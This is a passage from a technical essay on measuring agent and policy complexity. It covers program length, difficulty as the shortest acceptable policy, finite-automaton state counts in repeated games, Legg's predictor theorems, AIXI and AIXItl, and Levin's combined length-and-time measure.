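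He also plotted every agent's reward against its complexity. Complex agents did hardly better on average than simple ones, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.17 in the fresh runs. The best reward found up to a given complexity had correlations with complexity between 0.70 and 0.94, but a positive correlation was to be expected because this maximum can never fall as the limit rises. The plots also show structure that is absent from the random-acting agents' rewards. Under rule 184, rewards cluster around 0.95, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05, and almost no policy scores between 0.8 and 0.9, while the random agents all score about the same.

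To get a steadier measure, he calculated how many policies one must draw to have an even chance of finding one close to the best, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number. Simpler policies were more likely to be drawn. When "close" meant a reward at least three quarters of the way from the average to the best, rule 122 scored 7.38 with the smaller chained sample and 7.55 with the larger one, while rule 110's score rose from 3.10 to 8.87. He calls these measures more robust, which is fair for rule 122 but not for rule 110.

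The sample covers a much smaller share of the possible programs as they get longer. About 95 programs represent each group, but there are 216 possible programs of three instructions and nearly four quadrillion of twenty. The simplifier probably did most of the useful shortening, because the compressor worked on strings of at most 20 characters and compressors do badly on strings that short. Hernández-Orallo himself lists the reference machine as a limitation for small objects. The most complex agents measure only about 52 bits, so switching to a general-purpose language could easily reorder all of them. The study is therefore good evidence about policies in its own small language, and it shows that the procedure can be carried out.

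### Difficulty as the length of the simplest acceptable policy

The instability of the best policy led to a different definition the following year. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, scales results from 0 to 1 and calls a policy acceptable if its expected result is at least 1 − ε, for a chosen tolerance ε. The difficulty of a task μ is then

min { L(π) : the expected result of π in μ is at least 1 − ε },

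where L(π) is the length of the agent's program. This is the required complexity k(1 − ε) for a single task.

The idea comes from the C-test, an intelligence test in which the subject continues a series of letters. The series a, d, g, j has difficulty 9 and continues with m. The series c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has difficulty 14 and continues with d. In such a test, the program that generates the series is also the solution, so the two have the same complexity. In an interactive task, a complex environment can have a simple optimal policy, as in Legg and Hutter's example of an intricate environment where doing nothing is optimal. Hernández-Orallo argues that difficulty should be measured by the complexity of the policy. He objects to weighting environments by 2^(−K(μ)), as Legg and Hutter do, because a few simple environments then dominate the score.

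Under his definition, an agent with an 80-bit program cannot be acceptable at any task of difficulty above 80, because its own program would then be an acceptable 80-bit policy and the task's difficulty would be at most 80. Every agent's results therefore drop to zero beyond some difficulty. A tester can add up an agent's average success at each whole-number difficulty, weight every level equally, and still get a finite total.

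A single shortest policy may be an accident, so he also offers a version that counts every acceptable policy:

−½ log₂ Σ 2^(−2L(π)), summed over all acceptable π.

If the only acceptable policy is 20 bits, this gives 20. If there are two acceptable policies of 20 bits each, it gives 19.5, because a task with more solutions is slightly easier.

Difficulty is still hard to estimate because it depends on the reference machine, and a known policy gives only an upper bound. The search can also take a lot of computation. Hernández-Orallo quotes a report that finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running over two trillion programs. He replies that test designers can do this work once, in advance, and that a few well-chosen tasks are worth the effort.

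A task's difficulty also depends on the range of situations it includes. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) discusses a test given to dolphins and sea lions, in which the animal sees two panels of dots and has to choose one by quantity. If the tester always showed the same two panels in the same places, "choose the left one" would be an acceptable policy and the difficulty would be close to zero. If the dots vary at random, an acceptable policy has to compare quantities.

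### How estimates go wrong

Library code is easy to overlook. Suppose one agent calls a library search routine in a 20-character line, while another contains its own search code, which takes 5,000 bits. The first looks thousands of bits simpler only because nobody counted the routine, which it needs to run. Either the routine should be part of the language, so that both agents can call it, or both programs should include it.

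A specialised language can hide knowledge in the same way. Hernández-Orallo considers building the cellular automaton into the reference machine, so that describing an environment would take little more than its rule number. With only 256 rules, the descriptions could hardly differ in length by more than 8 bits, yet he doubts that anyone could write out a whole environment in less than a few thousand bits. An implausibly short program may mean that the language contains hidden knowledge, which one can check by writing an interpreter for it in a general language and seeing how much length that adds. If both agents use the specialised language, the interpreter adds the same amount to each, but one agent may rely on the language's built-in routines far more than the other, as Q did in language B.

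Learned tables cause the largest errors. For the chess program with a billion-byte network and 50,000 bytes of training code, counting the network would overstate K by a factor of about 20,000 or more. A compressor is unlikely to reveal the error, because it exploits repetition in the weights and cannot reconstruct the training. Detecting the error requires knowing how the table was produced. If the training also used recorded human games, the generating program has to include those records, and if they take up more space than the table, the table may be the shorter description.

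## Counting states instead of program length in repeated games

Game theorists usually measure an agent's complexity in states. They represent its policy, which they call a strategy, as a small machine called a finite automaton, and count the states of the smallest automaton that plays it. This count needs no reference machine, and an algorithm can compute it exactly for any strategy given as a finite automaton.

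### Five strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The automata are Moore machines. A Moore machine has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state. Each state has a fixed action, and a transition rule determines the next state from the current state and the opponent's move.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting pays more in a single round whatever the opponent does, but mutual defection leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation. In the repeated game, the same two players meet in round after round without end. Five well-known strategies need at most three states each:

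- Always-cooperate and always-defect have one state each, which they never leave.
- Grim trigger has two. It starts in a cooperating state and stays there until the opponent defects, which sends it to a defecting state for good.
- Tit-for-tat has the same two states but can go back. It enters the cooperating state whenever the opponent has just cooperated and the defecting state whenever the opponent has just defected.
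- Tit-for-two-tats has two cooperating states and one defecting state. One defection moves it from the first cooperating state to the second, and another in the next round moves it to the defecting state. Any cooperation by the opponent returns it to the start.

The table gives each strategy's long-run average payoff against all five, including a copy of itself.

| Strategy | States | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-two-tats | Average |
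|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Always-defect | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |

Opening rounds don't affect a long-run average. Always-defect earns 5 in each of its first two rounds against tit-for-two-tats and 1 in every later round, so its long-run average is 1.

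The one-state strategies average payoffs of 1.8 and 2.4, and the other three all average 2.6. A payoff of 2.6 requires only two states, so a third state doesn't raise the payoff in this pool, though it can in another. Suppose a sixth opponent defects in the first round and then plays tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat and this opponent retaliate against each other endlessly, so tit-for-tat averages 2.5 against it, while tit-for-two-tats overlooks the first defection and averages 3. Over all six opponents, tit-for-two-tats then averages 2.67 and tit-for-tat 2.58.

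More states can also help against the original five, if they do the right work. The following machine has seven:

| State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Defect | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Defect | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Defect | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | Cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Cooperate | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | Cooperate | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | Defect | 6 | 6 |

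It ends up defecting forever in state 3 against always-cooperate, which earns 5 a round. Against tit-for-two-tats it ends up alternating between states 6 and 7, which earns 4 because it never defects twice in a row. It ends up cooperating with tit-for-tat in state 5, for 3, and earns 1 against each of grim trigger and always-defect. The average is 2.8, and no strategy can do better against these five. A player who never defects first against the four that start by cooperating gets 3 from each of them and at most 1 from always-defect, for a total of at most 13. A player who does defect first gets at most 1 from grim trigger, 5 from always-cooperate, 4 from tit-for-two-tats, 3 from tit-for-tat and 1 from always-defect, for a total of at most 14.

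### Fewer states as a tie-breaker

In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) has players rank machines by long-run average payoff and break ties in favor of the machine with fewer states. He presents this as the limiting case of subtracting a tiny amount from a player's payoff in every round for each state in the machine, whether or not the machine uses it. Two machines are in equilibrium if neither player can do better on this ranking by changing only their own machine.

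Two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium:

1. Both start by cooperating, so neither ever sees a defection. Each averages 3, and neither machine enters its defecting state.
2. One player removes that state, which leaves always-cooperate. It still averages 3 against tit-for-tat and has one state instead of two, so the player prefers it.

That alone breaks the equilibrium, and the players may keep switching. The other player now faces always-cooperate and does best with always-defect, which averages 5 with a single state. The first player, who now averages 0, switches to always-defect as well and gets 1. Neither player can then gain by switching again, because nobody can average more than 1 against always-defect and no machine has fewer than one state.

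Two grim triggers fail in the same way. A threat can survive only if the states that carry it out also have some use in ordinary play. One solution is to start with the punishment. Suppose both machines defect for two rounds and then cooperate, and restart the two rounds of defection whenever the opponent departs from this pattern. Each machine has three states and averages 3. Cheating earns 5 once and then 1 twice, an average of 2.33. Neither player can drop a state either, because the opponent starts to cooperate only after two defections in a row, and a two-state machine cannot defect exactly twice and then cooperate while its opponent is defecting. (One round of punishment would be too short with these payoffs, since always-defect would earn 1 and 5 in turn, which also averages 3 but takes only one state.)

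Rubinstein considers such a pair unstable because both players could drop the punishment states after the opening rounds. His solution concept therefore requires that neither player wants to change machines at any point. Under it, a player never keeps a state just to count rounds if a change in the opponent's move could give the same signal. As a result, once play settles into a cycle, the two players always change their moves at the same time. In a game with two moves each, the cycle then consists either of mutual cooperation and mutual defection or of rounds in which exactly one player defects. He shows that mutual cooperation cannot occur in the first kind of cycle, so with his payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, the players either defect forever or take turns exploiting each other. If they take equal turns, each averages 1, compared with 2 under steady cooperation.

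Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied ordinary equilibrium, in which players choose their machines once. For symmetric games with two moves each, they found the same restriction to the two diagonals of the payoff table. Payoffs on the main diagonal, which in the prisoner's dilemma runs from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, are always attainable. Cooperation is therefore possible again, but most equilibria are still lost when players care even slightly about how many states their machines have.

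In these equilibria, moreover, the state count cannot rank the two players. A player who knows the opponent's machine can keep track of its current state and choose one best action for each state, so a best response never needs more states than the opponent has. Each player's machine is then no larger than the other's, and the two must be the same size. (With programs in place of automata, a best response may not even be computable.)

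### Why the count needs no reference machine

After any history, a strategy leaves the player with a rule for the rest of the game, called a continuation strategy. The smallest automaton that plays a strategy has as many states as the strategy has different continuation strategies, so this number depends on the strategy and not on how somebody draws the machine. *The complexity of interacting automata* (Gossner, Hernández and Peretz, 2016) credits this result to Neyman and to Kalai and Stanford.

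Tit-for-tat has two states. If the opponent has just cooperated, the player plays tit-for-tat as if from the start, and if the opponent has just defected, the player defects once and then continues with tit-for-tat. Tit-for-two-tats has three states, because a player who has just seen one defection and a player who has seen none both cooperate now but will respond differently to the next defection.

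If two histories lead an automaton to the same state, it plays the same way from then on, so there cannot be more continuation strategies than states. To complete the proof, we build an automaton with one state for each continuation strategy. It starts in the state for the whole strategy, each state plays the first move of its continuation strategy, and each move by the opponent leads to the state for the continuation strategy that remains. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, states the result for histories that agree with the player's own strategy. The rules "play the opposite of your last move" and "play up on odd rounds" therefore count as one strategy here if both start with up, whereas K(π) treats them as two policies.

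The definition uses only the moves of the game, so it involves no translation constant. It also covers every strategy, including those that no program computes, although the number of states may be infinite. Given a finite automaton, it is easy to find the smallest equivalent one. The procedure removes any states the automaton can never reach and groups the rest by the action they take. It then splits a group whenever the same move by the opponent sends two of its members to different groups, and repeats this until nothing splits. The number of groups is the strategy's complexity.

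If someone supplies a program instead, no algorithm can always return the count. The previous section described an agent that plays up forever unless a background computation stops. That agent has one continuation strategy if the computation runs forever and more than one if it stops, so an algorithm that always returned the count would solve the halting problem.

### A short program with infinitely many states

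Consider a player who defects on prime-numbered rounds and cooperates on all others, whatever the opponent does. One line of Python, with 47 characters, computes this rule from the round number n:

```
p=lambda n:n>1 and all(n%d for d in range(2,n))
```

It returns True when the player should defect. At seven bits a character it takes 329 bits, but no finite automaton plays this strategy. Suppose an automaton with m states did, and let its opponent always cooperate. Within m + 1 rounds the automaton must repeat a state, and from then on its moves repeat with some period d of at most m. Take a prime p after the repetition begins. The player defects on round p, so it must also defect on rounds p + d, p + 2d and so on, including p + pd. But p + pd equals p(1 + d), which is not prime.

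If later rounds count for less, a finite machine can still do almost as well. With a discount factor of 0.95, the rounds after the hundredth carry only 0.6 per cent of the total weight. A machine with 98 states can follow the rule through round 97 and then always cooperate, and it first departs from the rule in round 101.

Memory also raises the state count much more than it raises K. An automaton's only memory is its current state, so it needs 2^b states to remember b yes-or-no facts. The agent that learns a list of 10,000 coin tosses during its first pass and matches it afterwards has a short program. As an automaton, it would need more than 2^10,000 states, because each possible list leaves it with a different continuation strategy.

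A strategy with few states always has a fairly short program, because the program can store the machine as a table and read from it. When each player has two moves, the table for an m-state machine lists m actions and 2m next states. For 1,000 states that takes about 21,000 bits, plus a short program to read the table. The count of automata by Gossner and colleagues implies that a better encoding can save roughly half of this for large m, since the numbering of the states is arbitrary. The converse does not hold, because a strategy with a short program may have any number of states.

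### Wolfram's competitions between small machines

Five strategies chosen by hand are little evidence of whether larger machines usually do better. In *Games between Programs*, Wolfram (2026) let every small machine of several kinds play against the others. He objects to the prisoner's dilemma tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, which tit-for-tat won, because it included only the programs that people happened to submit.

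In *Games between Programs*, Wolfram counts 22 distinct finite automata with two states and 956 with three. He ranks them by their average payoff against all opponents in a class. In his version of matching pennies, the winner of a round gets 1 and the loser gets −1. His scale for the prisoner's dilemma differs from the one above and gives negative averages, so values closer to zero are better. The table shows the best results against two-state opponents. To find the ten-state machines, he started from a machine and kept random changes that did not lower its payoff, rather than searching the whole class.

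| States | Matching pennies | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.151 | −0.866 |
| 3 | 0.593 | −0.80 |
| 4 | full win against 16 of 22 | −0.77 |
| 10 (evolved) | full win against all 22 | −0.73 |

The best larger machines clearly do better. In matching pennies they succeed because different parts of the machine handle different opponents, and the ten-state winner settles into a different set of states depending on its opponent. But the gains depend on the opponents being smaller. When three-state machines play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, the best average is −0.885, slightly worse than the best two-state machine gets against its own class. The best two-state machine gets about −0.97 against three-state opponents.

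These are results for the best machine in each class, and a class with more machines has more chances to contain a good one. A larger machine picked at random has no advantage in matching pennies. If we reverse every action of the first machine in a contest and rewire the second to read each move as its opposite, both machines pass through the same states as before, but every match becomes a mismatch, so the result is reversed. Every contest has such a counterpart, so the average result over all possible machines of any two sizes is exactly zero. Longer programs also had hardly any average advantage in Hernández-Orallo's experiment.

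Grim trigger wins the prisoner's dilemma among two-state machines, although it takes the lead only after 13 rounds, and tit-for-tat ranks far lower. The two tie in the table of five strategies. The results probably differ because a complete list of machines includes many that defect for no reason and do not respond to retaliation, and the best reply to these is to keep defecting.

Neyman notes that in matching pennies, for any given size, a large enough machine can beat every machine of that size. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, constructs such a machine, which watches the opponent's moves until it can predict the rest and then plays against that prediction. This works only if the opponent cannot choose its machine at random. A player limited to n states can toss a coin n times and repeat the resulting list forever, and the larger machine would need about 2^n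 states to memorise it. Ben-Porath proves that as both machines grow, the larger one gains nothing in the limit unless its size grows exponentially with the size of the smaller one, so n^2 or even n^10 states are not enough against a machine with n states.

### When to count states and when to count bits

Counting states works better than measuring program length when the agents are small automata and the resource of interest is memory, as it is for Rubinstein's players. The count is exact, so a difference of one state is meaningful, whereas a difference of a few bits between two programs may disappear when they are written in another language. Rubinstein calls the measure naive and suggests that a better one might account for how complicated the transitions are. Game theorists have also measured complexity by the number of past rounds a strategy has to remember, but Ben-Porath points out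 that some intuitively simple strategies are infinitely complex by that measure.

Bits are a better unit than states for agents that count, calculate or learn. A player who repeats a typical list of 1,000 coin tosses has 1,000 states, while one who cooperates for 999,999 rounds and then defects forever has a million. Measuring in bits reverses the order, which fits the fact that the second strategy is far simpler to explain. The list takes about 1,000 bits, while the second player needs little more than the eight-character test n>999999.

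Counting the bits needed to pick a machine out of its class also allows comparisons between different kinds of machine. Wolfram's competitors included cellular automata and Turing machines, and the number of states in a Turing machine's rule table is not comparable with the number in a finite automaton, since the Turing machine also has a tape. There are 4,096 two-state Turing machines of his type, so picking one takes 12 bits, while picking one of the 5,832 possible wirings of a three-state automaton takes about 12.5. Against two-state automata in matching pennies, the best of these Turing machines averages 0.4 and the best three-state automaton 0.593. These bit counts leave out the program that runs each kind of machine, which would be much longer than 12 bits in any ordinary language. Some of the Turing machines never stop to make a move, so Wolfram has to leave their payoffs undefined,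 whereas a finite automaton always moves after a single step.

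## How long a program must be to reach a given performance

A short program can play any finite game with short rules as well as any player can, if nobody minds how long it runs. Take a game with a fixed number of rounds, finitely many moves and observations, and probabilities and rewards that are all fractions. A program can contain the rules, list every possible table of moves, work out the expected score of each table, and play by the best one. Its length is the length of the rules plus a constant c for the search, so

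k(x) ≤ K(μ) + c

for every score x that a player can reach in the game μ. A few thousand characters can hold the rules of chess and a search of this kind. The resulting program would play perfectly if it ever finished working out its first move.

A performance requires a long program only if the rules contain a lot of information, as in the game that rewards players for matching 10,000 coin tosses, or if the test is not a finite game of this kind. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) calls the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance "task complexity". It notes that this length has no upper limit and that no algorithm can compute it in general. Both facts follow from the special case of printing a given string. Access to extra data can make the shortest program shorter but never longer, because a program can ignore the data.

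### Legg's theorem on predictors

A test with a short description can require a long program to pass it. Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* asked how complex a program must be to predict sequences of 0s and 1s. Each predictor is given the symbols so far and guesses the next one, with unlimited time and memory. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it, and nobody has to know when it has made the last one.

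Predicting a single sequence rarely requires a long program. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and a predictor that contains this program is only slightly longer. Often a much simpler predictor is enough. For example, if a random string of a million bits repeats forever, a predictor that looks for a repeating block will learn it, just as the agent that started without its list of coin tosses learned the list during the first pass.

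No predictor learns every computable sequence, because for any predictor p Legg can build a sequence on which every guess is wrong. Each symbol is the opposite of what p guesses after seeing the symbols before it. If p first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, …. A predictor that guesses the symbol from two places back would learn that sequence, but if its first two guesses are 0, it gets every symbol of 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, … wrong.

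A program for the contradicting sequence needs only p and a few instructions that reverse p's guesses, so the sequence is at most a constant c more complex than p. Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. It never guesses a symbol of the contradicting sequence correctly, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. Therefore

K(p) > n − c.

Randomising does not help a predictor, because there is still a sequence in which each symbol is the one it is less likely to guess. On that sequence, the predictor is right at most about half the time.

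Legg also proves that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. The predictor contains a number h, which is how many programs of at most n bits print symbols forever. To guess symbol k + 1, it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols. It then checks these h programs in a fixed order and follows the first whose output agrees with the symbols so far. Once k is large enough, only the programs that print forever reach k + 1 symbols, and the observed symbols have ruled out those that print a wrong sequence. Since h is less than 2^(n+1), the predictor has at most n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits plus a constant. For n = 1,000 that is about 1,021 bits plus the constant.

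There are even single sequences, of complexity only slightly above n, that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, but they take an extremely long time to compute. Legg describes a predictor of fixed size that learns every sequence whose kth symbol some program prints in fewer than 2^k steps, for all k beyond some point. After k symbols, it runs every program of up to k bits for 2^(k+1) steps and predicts with the first one whose output matches the symbols so far. Legg notes that 2^(2^k), or a computable function that grows faster still, could replace 2^k. A long predictor is therefore necessary only for sequences that take longer to compute than whatever such limit the designer chose.

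### Powerful predictors that no proof can identify

Legg next proves that, for large enough n, no proof in a given consistent formal theory can establish that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The argument resembles the one for Chaitin's theorem. A program can search the theory's proofs for one that establishes this for some predictor p, then output p. The program's length is a constant plus roughly 2 log₂ n bits, so p can be no more complex than that. But a predictor that learns all these sequences must have a complexity above n − c, which is greater when n is large, so the search never succeeds.

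Yet infinitely many statements of this form are true, because the predictor with h built in exists for every n. For n = 1,000,000, h has fewer than 2^1,000,001 possible values. One of them gives a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million, but no proof can establish which one.

Legg estimates the limit at around n = 1,000 for reasonable theories and reference machines. Shen estimated the closely related limit on proofs about K at no more than about 100,000 bits, so Legg's figure presumably assumes a compact language. Both numbers are small compared with the size of ordinary software. Legg infers that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. He extends his results to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will be rewarded. The extension is sound if "powerful" means succeeding in every environment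 up to some complexity, but a much shorter program can be enough under a different standard of success.

### How a short program can come close to AIXI

The forum poster who introduced k(x, y) asked how small it becomes for large y, and the replies were rough guesses. One person thought a computable version of AIXI would fit on a page, and another suggested about 300 lines of code, which is 96,000 bits at 40 characters a line and eight bits a character. A third pointed out that a working program based on AIXI compiles to 3 megabytes, or 24 million bits, nearly all of it mathematical libraries. But that program considers only a small class of environments, and its author said that no amount of computing power would bring it close to AIXI. Its size is therefore not an upper bound on the program length required for AIXI's level of performance.

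A calculation gives a better answer. Fix the number of rounds and scale total reward so that it lies between 0 and 1, and let x* be the expected reward of AIXI under its own weighting of environments. No algorithm can compute x* exactly, but Hutter notes that an algorithm can approach it from below, with estimates that improve as more environment programs produce output. Each estimate comes with a policy that earns at least that much. Let d be the largest binary fraction of n digits that is smaller than x*. Then consider this program:

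The program contains d. It improves its estimate of x* until the estimate reaches d, and then plays the policy behind that estimate.

The search must end, because the estimates converge to x*, which is larger than d. The policy scores within 2^(−n) of AIXI. The program is roughly n + 2 log₂ n bits long, plus a constant for the search and a few bits for the number of rounds. Coming within a millionth of AIXI's score takes 20 binary digits, which add about 30 bits to the fixed code.

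This does not contradict Legg's theorem, because a weighted average gives little weight to failure in complex environments. Like every other program, this one has an environment that contradicts its predictions. If that environment has a complexity of 1,000 bits, failing in it completely lowers the program's score by at most 2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−301). Under Legg's criterion, the same failure excludes the program from the predictors that learn everything of complexity up to 1,000 bits.

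In both results, the required program length is also about n bits, although n means different things. Legg's n is the complexity of the hardest sequences that the predictor must learn, while in the calculation above it is the number of correct binary digits in the score. A program that had to come within 2^(−1,000) of AIXI's score would need 1,000 digits of x* by this method, and would be about as long as Legg's predictor for sequences of complexity up to 1,000 bits.

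The digits of x* and the number h both let the program determine when it has searched long enough. For modest accuracy, a fixed time limit may be enough instead, and even a huge one such as 10^(10^100) steps takes only a few characters to write. But some limits take far more to specify. Anyone who knew a limit longer than the running time of every program of up to 1,000 bits that eventually stops could run all those programs for that long, collect everything they print, and then name a string that none of them prints. That string has a complexity above 1,000 bits, so the limit must take nearly 1,000 bits to specify. The claim that a very short program can do as well as any other is correct only if the required accuracy doesn't demand a limit of this kind.

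The number of rounds also matters. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) considers computable predictors that stay close to the universal predictor that AIXI relies on. It uses a separate predictor for each target and each number of rounds, and shows that no single computable predictor stays within a fixed distance of the universal one over all numbers of rounds. Nobody could confirm that a given program had scored close to the maximum, because the Legg–Hutter score is uncomputable, as *From AGI to ASI* points out.

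### Trading length for running time

The required complexity k(x, y) counts only programs that reach the score x within y steps. This time limit makes it computable in finite games. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives the conditions: the sets of actions and observations are finite, the number of rounds is fixed, a program can compute the environment exactly, and an agent may take only a limited number of steps per move. An agent that runs out of time plays a default action. A program can then calculate every agent's score, so one can try all programs in order of length and stop at the first that scores at least x. If the machine reads at most one bit of the agent's program per step, the search can end even when no program qualifies, because the machine never reaches the later bits of a very long program.

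Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines work-bounded complexity, which is closely related to k(x, y). It is the length of the shortest input with which a given system reaches a given performance level within a given amount of work. If the system is the reference machine and work is measured in its steps, the input is a program and the two measures are the same.

Sunehag's example is a search for a string of n bits, given a test that accepts only the right one. The searcher receives the first j bits as a hint and tries every completion in order. If the right string is all 1s, it always comes last, so the search takes 2^(n−j) tests. With n = 40 and no hint, that is about 1.1 trillion tests. A 10-bit hint reduces it to about 1.07 billion, and a searcher limited to a million tests needs a 21-bit hint. Each added bit of length halves the remaining time. Sunehag points out that these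 counts apply only to this search procedure and that another method may be faster.

A program that breaks a code can also be either short and slow or longer and fast. Hutter observes that a very short program can decrypt a message encrypted with RSA, since the public key determines its two prime factors, but that finding the factors takes extremely long. If the key has 2,048 bits, a program that contains one of the factors is about 1,024 bits longer and decrypts the message quickly.

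A faster program isn't always longer. Sunehag describes a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. Each step adds to every cell the value of its right-hand neighbour and keeps the remainder after division by 2. A program that simulates every step needs 524,800 updates to find the value of one cell after 1,024 steps. But because 1,024 is a power of 2, most contributions cancel, and the result is the cell's starting value plus that of the cell 1,024 places to its right, again keeping the remainder after division by 2. A program that adds these two values is about as short as the one that simulates every step, and far faster.

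A longer program cannot always compensate for a shorter running time. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that on some tasks, policies with more running time do arbitrarily better than policies with less, provided that the two time limits grow at sufficiently different rates. So for some scores x and time limits y, there may be no program of any permitted length that reaches x within y.

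### Levin's sum

The mathematician Leonid Levin combined length and time into one number. Applied to performance, his measure is

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t(p) : program p scores at least x },

where |p| is the length of p in bits and t(p) is its running time in steps. One additional bit of length costs as much as a doubling of the time. A 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps costs about the same as a 30-bit program that takes one.

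The logarithm reflects the time it takes to find a program by search. Levin's search method runs all programs at once and gives each a share of the running time that halves with every additional bit. A program of L bits that needs t steps finishes after about 2^L × t steps in total, and the logarithm of that total is L + log₂ t. In Sunehag's example, a hint of j bits adds j to the length and subtracts j from the logarithm of the time. Levin's sum is therefore about 40 plus a constant for every hint, so hints and searching are interchangeable under this measure.

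For noughts and crosses, running time hardly affects the sum. The plain minimax program goes through about 550,000 positions, counting repeats, before its first move. Even at 1,000 steps per position, its running time adds only 29 bits to its length of roughly 2,000 bits. The table player is much faster, but its table takes about 4,100 bits, so minimax still has the smaller sum.

A program can have a low Levin sum and still be too slow for anyone to use. A search of 10^120 steps adds only about 399 bits, so a chess program that could never finish its first move would have a lower sum than a usable one with a few thousand bits of extra instructions. The sum measures how hard a program is to find from nothing and run, not whether it can move within the time limit.

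### AIXItl, the best agent within two limits

Hutter's agent AIXItl limits both length and time. It aims to do as well as any program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per round, without containing that program. To allow a comparison between candidates, he has each of them output an action together with a claim, its estimate of the reward it can expect from then on. A candidate is valid if its claims never exceed the expected reward under AIXI's weighting of environments. AIXItl then works as follows:

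1. It goes through all strings of a fixed length, l_P, and picks out those that are proofs that some program is valid.
2. It keeps the programs with such a proof and discards any that are longer than l bits.
3. In every round it runs each remaining program for up to t steps. If a program doesn't finish, its claim counts as 0.
4. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

Hutter ranks agents by their claims. One agent is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than another if its claim is at least as high in every round of every history. This is a partial order, because one agent may make the higher claim after some histories and the other agent after others. He proves that AIXItl ranks at least as high as every program that stays within the limits l and t and has a proof of validity within the limit l_P.

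AIXItl itself is short. Apart from a fixed amount of code, it contains only the numbers l, t and l_P, so its length grows with the logarithm of their product. But its running time is on the order of 2^l × t per round, and for l = 1,000 the factor 2^l is about 10^301. It also searches for proofs once at the start, which takes on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps, and l_P is typically much larger than l.

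AIXItl thus confirms the forum poster's expectation that k(x, y) becomes small when y is large, but it is shorter only because it runs longer. A program of l bits that takes t steps per round has a Levin sum of l + log₂ t for one round. AIXItl replaces the l bits with a factor of 2^l in running time, and log₂(2^l × t) is also l + log₂ t. AIXItl is therefore no simpler by this measure than the program it replaces, even without counting the proofs.

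Ranking programs by their claims also differs from ranking them by performance. As Hutter acknowledges, one program may choose good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify a high claim, and another may be valid but have no short proof of its validity. AIXItl can miss both. It can also switch programs from round to round, which is a problem if the new program cannot continue what the old one began. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through, though a change between games would do no harm.

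### Other resources and other prices

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for measuring an agent's cost separates the resources that go into preparing an agent from those that go into each move. It represents the policy as an automaton with finitely many states, the automaton's transition rule as a circuit of logic gates, and the circuit as the output of a program. The cost has five parts:

- the length of the program;
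- the time the program takes to produce the circuit;
- the memory the program needs to do so;
- the time for running the circuit, measured by its size;
- the memory for running it, which is the depth of the circuit or the logarithm of the number of states, whichever is larger.

The total is a weighted sum that uses the logarithm of each of the two times. Program length has a weight of 1, and some of the other weights may be zero. Kosoy uses logarithms for the same reason as Levin, so that searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much to the total as writing n bits into the program.

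AlphaZero is a program that learned Go by playing against itself. The code for a version that trains for one game before it meets an opponent is only a few characters different in length from the code for a version that trains for 10^20 games. On Kosoy's scale, the longer training adds about 66 bits if preparation time has a weight of 1, and 664 if it has a weight of 10. Kosoy's scale can give training and playing different weights, whereas Levin's sum counts steps before and during the game equally.

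The mathematics doesn't determine how much weight to give each component of complexity, and the choice can reverse the order of two agents. Suppose one agent's program is 60 bits shorter than another's but takes 2^50 times as long to prepare. The shorter program has the lower total complexity as long as each doubling of preparation time counts for less than 1.2 bits. Someone who trains an agent once and uses it for years should give preparation time a low weight. The restriction to finitely many states also excludes agents whose memory grows without limit, such as the player who defects on prime-numbered rounds.

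The choice of resource also determines whether the measure is computable. McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, objects that Legg and Hutter's score needs a reward from outside, and instead derives one from the environment and a chosen resource, such as program length, running time or energy. If the resource is the number of actions, a program can compute the measure in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If it is program length, the measure is uncomputable without an oracle, an added device that answers questions no program can. McCane interprets the gap between the measures with and without the oracle as the amount an agent has to learn.

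In a maze, for example, finding the shortest program that reaches the exit is harder than finding the fewest moves to it. To find the fewest moves, one marks the squares reachable in one move, then those reachable in two, and so on until the exit is marked. Finding the shortest program requires running candidate programs, and some of them compute forever without making a move. A time limit would remove this difficulty, as it does for k(x, y), but the answer would then depend on the limit.

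### Whether complexity limits self-improvement

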